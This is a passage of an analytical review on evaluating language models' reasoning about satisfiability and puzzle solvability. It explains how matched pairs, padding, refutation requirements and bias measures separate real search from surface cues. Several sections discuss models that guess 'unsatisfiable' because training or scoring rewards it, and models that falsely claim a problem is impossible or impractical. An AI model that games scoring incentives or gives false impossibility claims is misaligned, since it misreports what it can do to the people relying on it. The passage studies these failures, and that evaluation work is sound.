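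| Qwen3-1.7B, all | 23.0 | 25.5 | 41.7 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, easy mazes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 85.6 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, hard mazes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 80.0 | 79.0 |

The researchers do not report false impossibility claims separately, so it is unclear whether training made them more common. A large rise seems unlikely for Qwen3-4B, which solved more of the solvable problems in every category after training. In the category of graphs where the route must return to its start, it solved only 41.1% of the solvable ones, but it often answered that they were beyond its capabilities. Wrong answers of all kinds made up about 5% of its replies in that category, so it called at most about 11% of the solvable graphs unsolvable.

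The smaller model's maze results look much more like guessing. It correctly identified nearly all the blocked easy mazes but solved none of the open ones. It almost never answered that a maze was beyond its ability, so its replies to open mazes must have been either invalid paths or false claims of impossibility. Training gave it an incentive to guess here too, since 59 of the 159 training mazes were unsolvable and a model that could solve none would still have gained slightly by calling every maze unsolvable.

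Training needed both unsolvable examples and a penalty for false claims. Qwen3-1.7B recognised 4.2% of unsolvable problems when it trained with the penalty but only on solvable problems. It recognised 85.0% when it trained on both kinds without the penalty. Adding the penalty lowered that to 74.2% but raised accuracy on solvable problems from 21.6% to 24.2%.

Surface cues may have contributed to the improvement. The researchers made some graphs unsolvable by removing important edges, so a low edge count could have suggested the answer. The mazes are better controlled because an unsolvable maze differs from a solvable one by a single blocked square.

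Tests on two unfamiliar types of puzzle gave mixed results. The first type was logic puzzles in which a list of clues determines who owns what. After training, Qwen3-4B recognised 87.0% of the unsolvable ones, up from 69.0%, and solved 8.8% of the solvable ones, up from 2.0%. Qwen3-1.7B also recognised more of the unsolvable ones, 47.3%, up from 36.0%, but it solved fewer of the solvable ones, 5.3%, down from 9.0%. A stronger bias towards answering "unsolvable" would produce that pattern, although with 100 solvable puzzles the fall could be due to chance. On the second type, sliding-tile puzzles, Qwen3-4B recognised only 15.8% of the unsolvable positions after training, up from none.

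## Tests that separate the shortcut from reasoning

A model that uses only the shortcut can get almost full marks on a benchmark. Suppose a test contains 100 short formulas, 95 of them satisfiable, and 100 long ones, 95 of them unsatisfiable. A model that calls every short formula satisfiable and every long one unsatisfiable gets 190 of the 200 right, or 95%. A model that searches properly but gets one formula in ten wrong scores 90% and ranks below it. Random formulas far from the threshold are imbalanced in this way, and Madusanka and colleagues point out that any algorithm can easily score well there.

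Exposing a rule that calls long formulas unsatisfiable and short ones satisfiable requires splitting the errors by both satisfiability and length. Splitting by satisfiability alone doesn't reveal the rule, because it misjudges only 5 of the 100 satisfiable formulas and 5 of the 100 unsatisfiable ones. Splitting by length as well shows that it rejects all five long satisfiable formulas and none of the 95 short ones. Five formulas are too few to detect a weaker tendency, such as a model following the rule a third of the time.

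If the test instead has 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas at each length, the length rule scores 50%. Flipping a coin and always answering "satisfiable" also score 50%, so accuracy alone doesn't show which strategy a model is using. The strategies differ in how often they call satisfiable formulas unsatisfiable. The length rule rejects every long satisfiable formula and no short one, a coin flip rejects about half of each, and always answering "satisfiable" rejects none.

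### Matched pairs

Balancing satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas at each length still leaves other cues, such as sign balance. A matched pair removes nearly all of them, because its two formulas are almost identical and only one has a solution. A rule based only on length gives both formulas the same answer, so it gets exactly one right.

Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, used such pairs to train NeuroSAT, a neural network that reads a formula as a graph instead of as text. They wanted to keep the network from relying on "crude statistics", which can predict the answer perfectly in a carelessly built dataset. They made each pair as follows:

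1. Add random clauses one at a time, running a solver after each.
2. Stop when a clause makes the formula unsatisfiable. This formula is the unsatisfiable member of the pair.
3. Flip the sign of one part of that last clause. The result is the satisfiable member.

Step 3 always works. The formula had solutions before the last clause was added, and all of them must break that clause, or the formula would still be satisfiable. A broken clause has only false parts, so flipping any one of them makes the clause true in all of those solutions.

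With 40 variables, the formulas had almost 200 clauses on average, and the members of a pair differed in one sign out of about a thousand. NeuroSAT classified 85% of the formulas correctly, including 96% of the unsatisfiable ones, but it wrongly called 27% of the satisfiable ones unsatisfiable. Surface cues don't explain these errors well. NeuroSAT's output weakly favoured "unsatisfiable" until it found a solution, then switched to "satisfiable" with high confidence. Selsam and colleagues could read a complete solution from its activations for 70% of the satisfiable formulas. Its false claims of unsatisfiability seem to come from failed searches, and a language model's false claims might too.

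Zhang and colleagues made pairs for testing language models by starting from unsatisfiable formulas with densities of 3.5 to 4.0. They tried three edits in order and stopped as soon as a solver found the formula satisfiable:

1. Flip the sign of one part of a randomly chosen clause.
2. Replace one part of a clause with a different variable.
3. Delete a clause.

This gave every unsatisfiable formula a satisfiable partner. Deleting a clause makes the partner slightly shorter, but a test can avoid deletions. If deleting a clause makes a formula satisfiable, so does flipping a sign in that clause, for the same reason that NeuroSAT's step 3 works. Both formulas in every pair can therefore have the same length.

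### Scoring pairs

Zhang and colleagues score a model by its Accurate Differentiation Rate (ADR), the share of pairs of one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable formula in which it judges both correctly. If s is the share of satisfiable formulas it judges correctly and u the share of unsatisfiable ones, ADR is at most the smaller of s and u and at least the larger of s + u − 1 and 0. A model that always answers "satisfiable" has an accuracy of 50% and an ADR of 0%. One that gets every satisfiable formula and 60% of the unsatisfiable ones right has an accuracy of 80% and an ADR of 60%. NeuroSAT's rates of 73% for s and 96% for u would put its ADR between 69% and 73%.

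Each model received 70 pairs at each size. With 5 or 10 variables, all models recognised nearly all the satisfiable formulas, so they rarely called one unsatisfiable, but their results on the unsatisfiable formulas varied widely. With 25 variables, GPT-5 had an ADR of 0.79. Most models without reasoning training scored below 0.2 from that size upwards, and every model except GPT-5 had an accuracy close to 50%.

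GPT-5's ADR fell to 0.35 at 50 variables, but only about 20% of those runs finished before timing out. The score must exclude the unfinished runs, since counting them as failures would have kept it at or below about 0.2. If the researchers again used 70 pairs, the score is based on at most about 14 of them, and the formulas GPT-5 finished may have been easier than the rest. GPT-5 would also be unlikely to time out so often if it were guessing quickly from length.

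The other models scored lower than random guessing would, since a coin flip for each formula would give an ADR of 0.25. When accuracy is 50%, a model gets as many pairs completely wrong as completely right, so an ADR below 0.2 means that it gave both formulas the same verdict in more than 60% of pairs. These models usually lean towards "satisfiable", so in most of those pairs they probably called the unsolvable formula satisfiable, rather than calling the solvable one unsatisfiable. To test for the shortcut, researchers would need to report how often a model called both formulas in a pair unsatisfiable.

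A high ADR is good evidence of reasoning, because length and density can't produce it and most other cues barely differ within a pair. A low ADR can come from shallow heuristics, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, but also from a model that searches for a solution and runs out of time or loses track of a value. Requiring two right answers also lowers the score by itself. In a small test on graph colouring problems with 30 vertices, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 77% and an ADR of 0.60. Zhang and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that accuracy overstates reasoning. But a model with 77% accuracy and independent errors within each pair would get both answers right in about 59% of pairs, so chance alone could explain the gap.

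To correct for lucky guesses, researchers can subtract the share of pairs where both answers are wrong from ADR. The result always equals s + u − 1, which they can calculate from the two error rates without knowing which formulas are paired. Matched pairs therefore help mainly by removing cues from the test set, and less by requiring both answers to be right.

### Pairs in easier and different forms

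Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on formulas with two-part clauses, which a quick, exact method can solve. GPT-5's ADR stayed high up to the largest size tested, 50 variables. DeepSeek's reasoning model dipped at 25 variables, and Claude Opus 4 failed almost every pair above 10 variables, mostly by calling unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable. GPT-5's decline on three-part clauses is therefore probably due more to the growing search than to the number of variables. The comparison doesn't control for formula length, because formulas with two-part clauses become unsatisfiable at a much lower density and so tend to be shorter.

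They also translated the three-part pairs into two other problems that have a solution exactly when the original formula does. One is vertex cover, which asks whether a limited number of vertices can touch every edge of a graph. The other is packing objects into a three-dimensional space. Across all models, the verdict on the formula matched the verdict on its vertex cover version 75.3% of the time and on its packing version 80.2% of the time.

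This agreement is weak evidence of reasoning, because a model that always answered "yes" would agree with itself every time. The disagreements are more informative. When the verdicts on a formula and its vertex cover version differed, the formula verdict was right in 73% of cases. At 25 variables, GPT-5's ADR fell from 0.79 on formulas to about 0.27 on vertex cover. The standard translation turns about 94 clauses into nearly 600 edges, so the graph version may be harder simply because it is longer. The scores don't show whether the extra errors were false impossibility claims.

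### Dense formulas that have a solution

The alleged shortcut concerns over-constrained formulas, but all of Zhang and colleagues' three-part pairs lie below the threshold. A model that used density as a cue would call both formulas in a pair satisfiable. It would make the same mistakes as a model that always answers "satisfiable", so testing on these pairs can't distinguish the two.

Their editing method is hard to apply at higher densities. Changing a single clause can make a formula satisfiable only if every unsatisfiable core (a minimal contradictory set of clauses) contains that clause. Dense random formulas usually contain many different cores, so no single edit removes them all.

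Starting from a satisfiable formula avoids this problem. A program can plant a solution at high density and keep the formula if it has no other solution. It then picks a clause in which that solution makes only one literal true and negates that literal. The solution now breaks the clause, and a solver can confirm that no other assignment satisfies the changed formula. This works even for the extreme case of the ten-variable formula with all 840 clauses that "all true" satisfies. Changing x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z to ¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z makes it unsatisfiable, because every other assignment still breaks dozens of clauses. Both formulas in such a pair have the same traces of planting except for one sign, so sign balance can't reveal which one is satisfiable.

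Formulas with more variables can contain even more clauses and still be satisfiable. The general limit in *Microscopic Structure of Random 3-SAT* (2026) allows a satisfiable formula with 30 variables to contain up to 28,420 different clauses, while a density of 9 clauses per variable requires only 270.

The missing test would measure how often a model answers "unsatisfiable" when every formula has a solution. Three groups of formulas are enough to separate the number of clauses from density:

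| Variables | Clauses | Density | False claims if clause count is the cue | False claims if density is the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 3 | few | few |
| 30 | 90 | 3 | many | few |
| 10 | 90 | 9 | many | many |

A model that searches poorly could also make more false claims in the last two groups, because the 30-variable formulas have far more assignments to try and dense formulas tend to have fewer solutions. For the ten-variable groups, a program can count solutions by checking all 1,024 assignments, so researchers could compare only formulas with the same number of solutions. Backtracking should then be easier on the dense formulas, because each guess forces more values. If a model still called more of the dense formulas unsatisfiable, poor search would be an unlikely explanation.

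### Making a problem longer without changing it

Padding tests change the surface of a problem while preserving its answer. Each kind of padding isolates a different cue:

- Writing every clause of a ten-variable, 30-clause formula three times gives 90 clauses and raises the density from 3 to 9, but leaves the solutions as they were.
- Longer variable names add tokens without changing the number of clauses or the density.
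- Easily satisfied clauses on new variables add length and can keep the density constant, although they also add a little work.
- Renaming variables and shuffling clauses keeps the length about the same and tests whether the model depends on a familiar layout.

A model may make more mistakes on a padded problem because it processes clauses less accurately in a longer text. Testing a matched pair of formulas, one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable, helps distinguish this from a length cue. If the model uses length as a cue for unsatisfiability, padding should produce more errors on the satisfiable formula and fewer on the unsatisfiable one. If it is processing clauses less accurately, errors should usually increase on both.

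In several tests, Es-sebbani and colleagues added irrelevant clauses to formulas with two-part clauses. They added 25 to formulas with about 75 clauses, and 30 to formulas with about 20. On three families of satisfiable formulas, four reasoning models gave significantly fewer valid assignments after the padding. Padding made no significant difference on unsatisfiable formulas, though it should have improved accuracy there if the models treated length as a sign of unsatisfiability. The results for satisfiable formulas combine wrong assignments with false claims of unsatisfiability, so they don't show how often padding led a model to make such a claim.

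The researchers also doubled a 50-clause formula by adding a copy of it with new variable names. The doubled formula was about as hard for the models as one with 100 different clauses, and their written working rarely mentioned the repetition. Shuffling the clauses significantly changed accuracy in every family, improving it in one. When another language model rewrote each clause as a short passage in a spy, heist or detective story, accuracy dropped by about 25 points. The stories made the text longer and the logic harder to extract, so the drop can't be attributed to length.

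Their main results come closer to the missing test because they include verdicts on satisfiable formulas of very different lengths. In one family, apart from a single clause that connects the two halves, half of the variables appear only in clauses such as p ∨ q and the other half only in clauses such as ¬r ∨ ¬s. Setting the first half to true and the second half to false satisfies every clause except perhaps the connecting one, and if that clause fails, changing one variable satisfies the whole formula. The ratio of clauses to variables stays about the same as the formulas grow. The table gives the percentage of satisfiable formulas that each model failed to call satisfiable, out of 60 prompts at each length.

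| Model | 20 clauses | 100 clauses | 150 clauses | 200 clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0.0 | 11.7 | 20.0 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.0 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

GPT-OSS had no replies cut off by the output limit, so most of its errors are probably false impossibility claims. They became common only above 100 clauses, as the charge predicts, even though a solution in this family is always easy to find. However, GPT-OSS also struggled to solve the longer formulas. It gave a valid assignment for every formula with 20 clauses but for only 23.3% of those with 200. The unsatisfiable formulas stop at 100 clauses, so the study does not test whether GPT-OSS also became better at recognising them at 200, as it would if it relied on length. OLMo's figures are less certain because 3% of its replies across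 the whole study were cut off, and Es-sebbani and colleagues counted these as wrong.

### Length and the difficulty of a proof

Longer formulas often need longer proofs, so an apparent effect of length may be an effect of difficulty. Researchers can separate the two by comparing unsatisfiable formulas of the same length that differ in how hard they are to refute.

Tseitin formulas are well suited to separating the shortcut from reasoning. They describe a network of points joined by lines. Each line is a variable that can be on or off, and each point requires either an odd or an even number of its lines to be on. Each line that is on is counted at both ends, so the counts at all the points must add up to an even number. If an odd number of points require an odd count, the requirements can't all be met.

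This argument takes a few sentences, but most solvers instead use resolution, a simpler kind of reasoning that combines two clauses at a time. Resolution proofs are short for ladder-shaped networks but grow exponentially with network size for expanders, which are networks where every group of points has many connections to the rest.

In *Beyond Clause Count*, Jiang and Cai (2026) gave language models Tseitin formulas with matched clause counts. Families of formulas based on different kinds of network still differed substantially in difficulty, so the number of clauses can't explain the models' results. They also found that overall accuracy often hid a strong bias towards one verdict. However, the comparison did not isolate the difficulty of the proof. Verma (2026) notes in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* that the number of variables, text length and clause size still varied between the families.

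Verma matched these features more closely. The test used formulas with 12 to 30 variables, 60 from each of four families. The table shows each model's accuracy and the solver effort, measured as the median number of dead ends the solver Glucose reached at about 24 variables.

| Family | Density | Solver dead ends | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expander, unsatisfiable | 2.7 | 113 | 18% | 53% | 30% |
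| Ladder, unsatisfiable | about 2.5 | 33 | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Random, unsatisfiable | 6 | 11 | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Random, satisfiable | 3 | 2.5 | 92% | 100% | 38% |

Solver effort seems to be a poor measure of what these models find difficult, at least at this size. Ladders have easier proofs than expanders, and Llama 3.3 and Mistral did better on them, but Llama 4 did much worse. Across all the unsatisfiable formulas, the three models were slightly more accurate on those that took the solver more work.

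For a given number of variables, the random unsatisfiable formulas are the densest and therefore the longest. A model that used density or length as a sign of unsatisfiability should have done best on them. Llama 4 called essentially all of them satisfiable, yet it correctly called about half of the much sparser expander formulas unsatisfiable. This is strong evidence that Llama 4 doesn't use a simple density or length cue at densities up to 6. It doesn't rule out a cue that takes effect only at higher densities.

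### A false impossibility claim from a familiar pattern

Verma also found that Llama 3.3 relied on a different surface cue. By the pigeonhole principle, four pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only three. Logicians often use formulas requiring such an arrangement as examples of unsatisfiability. Llama 3.3 correctly called the standard versions with three to seven holes unsatisfiable. Verma then renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses in 15 ways for each size, which changes neither the answer nor the length of the shortest resolution proof. Llama 3.3 got only 5 of the 75 new versions right, so its correct answers on the standard versions evidently depended on how the formulas were written.

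The same habit may lead models to call satisfiable formulas unsatisfiable. Verma tested Llama 3.3 on 48 satisfiable formulas that resembled pigeonhole problems and 48 random satisfiable formulas with the same numbers of variables and the same densities. It called 9 of the lookalikes unsatisfiable, compared with 1 of the random formulas. Length and density can't explain this difference, but the model could have mistaken the lookalikes for a famous impossible problem. The lookalikes may also have been harder to solve, since formulas with the same density can have different numbers of solutions.

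Llama 4's rate was about 2 points higher on the lookalikes, and neither model's difference reached the 25 points that Verma's protocol required as proof of this kind of pattern recognition. The result is therefore only tentative evidence about one model, but it shows why a test for surface cues has to cover more than length.

### Asking for a witness or a refutation

Requiring a witness with every "satisfiable" verdict exposes lucky guesses, but it doesn't catch false "unsatisfiable" verdicts. It may even encourage them, because "unsatisfiable" becomes the only verdict a model can give without evidence.

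A fair test therefore also requires a refutation. Resolution provides a standard format that a program can check line by line. If one clause contains x and another contains ¬x, resolution joins their remaining parts into a new clause. For the four clauses x ∨ y, x ∨ ¬y, ¬x ∨ y and ¬x ∨ ¬y, a complete refutation has three steps:

1. Combine x ∨ y and x ∨ ¬y to get x.
2. Combine ¬x ∨ y and ¬x ∨ ¬y to get ¬x.
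3. Combine x and ¬x to get a clause with no parts, which nothing can satisfy.

Ma and Hu (2025), in *Logically Constrained Decoding*, asked ChatGPT-5 for a resolution refutation of the pigeonhole problem with three holes. It produced 74 valid steps, some useless or repetitive, and then a false claim at step 75 that it had reached a contradiction. Claude Sonnet 4 failed in similar ways. In Verma's test, which scored only the verdict, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 3 got full marks on the same problem.

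A model that fails to write a valid refutation hasn't necessarily guessed. ChatGPT-5 could surely have explained why four pigeons don't fit into three holes, which is a sound reason for answering "unsatisfiable" but not a resolution proof. Some formulas have no short resolution proof, so a test that required one would penalise a model for leaving out a proof too long to write. For formulas with ten variables, a test could accept a list of cases with the clause that fails in each. Such a list never needs more than 1,024 cases and usually needs far fewer, such as three for the 49-clause formula that GPT-4 Turbo called impractical.

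Ma and Hu also built a program that, before a model writes each token, blocks every token that can't lead to a valid resolution step. A model restricted this way could never complete a refutation of a satisfiable formula, because none exists. It could still fail to refute an unsatisfiable formula.

### Allowing "undecided"

When a test has no "undecided" option, a model that gives up can appear to be claiming impossibility, as happened in the GPT-4 Turbo transcript. Unreadable replies can cause a similar misreading. In Verma's tests, Mistral Large 3 was right on only 38% of the random satisfiable formulas, but at most about 4% of its replies were false claims of impossibility, because 58% contained no verdict that the program could read. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave no readable verdict on 77.8% of Verma's formulas, and Verma left it out of the main comparison.

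Allowing "undecided" as an answer is not enough if guessing scores higher on average. Suppose a right answer earns one point, "undecided" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses k points. Guessing then scores higher whenever the chance of being right exceeds k/(k + 1), which is 50% for a one-point penalty. In the unbalanced test of 200 formulas, guessing from length is right 95% of the time, so "undecided" is the better choice only if the penalty is more than 19 points. Balancing the answers at each length works much better, because guessing from length is then right half the time and a penalty slightly above one point, like the one Sun and Meel used in training, is enough.

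### Comparing a model with a surface-only classifier

Researchers can train a simple classifier on a test to estimate how well surface features predict its answers. Xu and colleagues' classifier, which correctly judged 70% to 75% of their balanced random formulas, is a good template. Of its 61 features, 7 describe the size of the formula, 13 the balance of signs and 29 the graph of connections between variables and clauses. Computing all the features except those based on fractional values takes about a tenth of a second for a 550-variable formula. If a language model can't beat such a classifier on the same formulas, its score is not evidence of search.

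The classifier must not be able to solve the problems itself, so Xu and colleagues left out features based on short solver runs. This precaution matters even more for formulas with ten variables, because nearly any partial search will solve them.

Comparing individual errors is more informative than comparing overall scores. If a language model and the classifier wrongly reject the same satisfiable formulas much more often than chance would produce, the model probably uses similar cues. But the overlap could also arise because formulas with few solutions may both look unsatisfiable and be hard to solve. A model that beats the classifier could still be using a cue the classifier lacks, such as the pigeonhole pattern that Llama 3.3 seems to have recognised.

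### Separating ability from answer bias

Two numbers summarise a model's verdicts on a balanced test. The first, s + u − 1, measures how well the model distinguishes satisfiable from unsatisfiable formulas. It is 100% for a perfect solver and 0% for any model whose answers don't depend on whether a solution exists. The second is the share of problems that the model calls unsatisfiable, which should be 50%. SATBench's results for puzzles of different lengths give these values:

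| Model | Measure | 4–19 clauses | 20–30 clauses | 31–50 clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 22 models | Ability to distinguish | 52.5% | 18.1% | 6.6% |
| Average of 22 models | "Unsatisfiable" answers | 43.9% | 36.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Ability to distinguish | 93.0% | 77.1% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | "Unsatisfiable" answers | 51.7% | 51.0% | 56.1% |

On the longest puzzles, the average model could hardly tell whether a solution existed. The models were more accurate on satisfiable puzzles, and Wei and colleagues concluded that these are easier to solve. But a bias towards answering "satisfiable" would give the same pattern even if both kinds were equally hard, and the second measure suggests that the models had this bias.

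R1 shifted slightly towards "unsatisfiable" on the longest puzzles, but its ability to tell satisfiable puzzles from unsatisfiable ones fell much more, so its additional errors came mainly from failing to solve the puzzles. Giving R1 the same puzzles with an "undecided" option would help show whether the small shift comes from a length cue or from abandoned searches.
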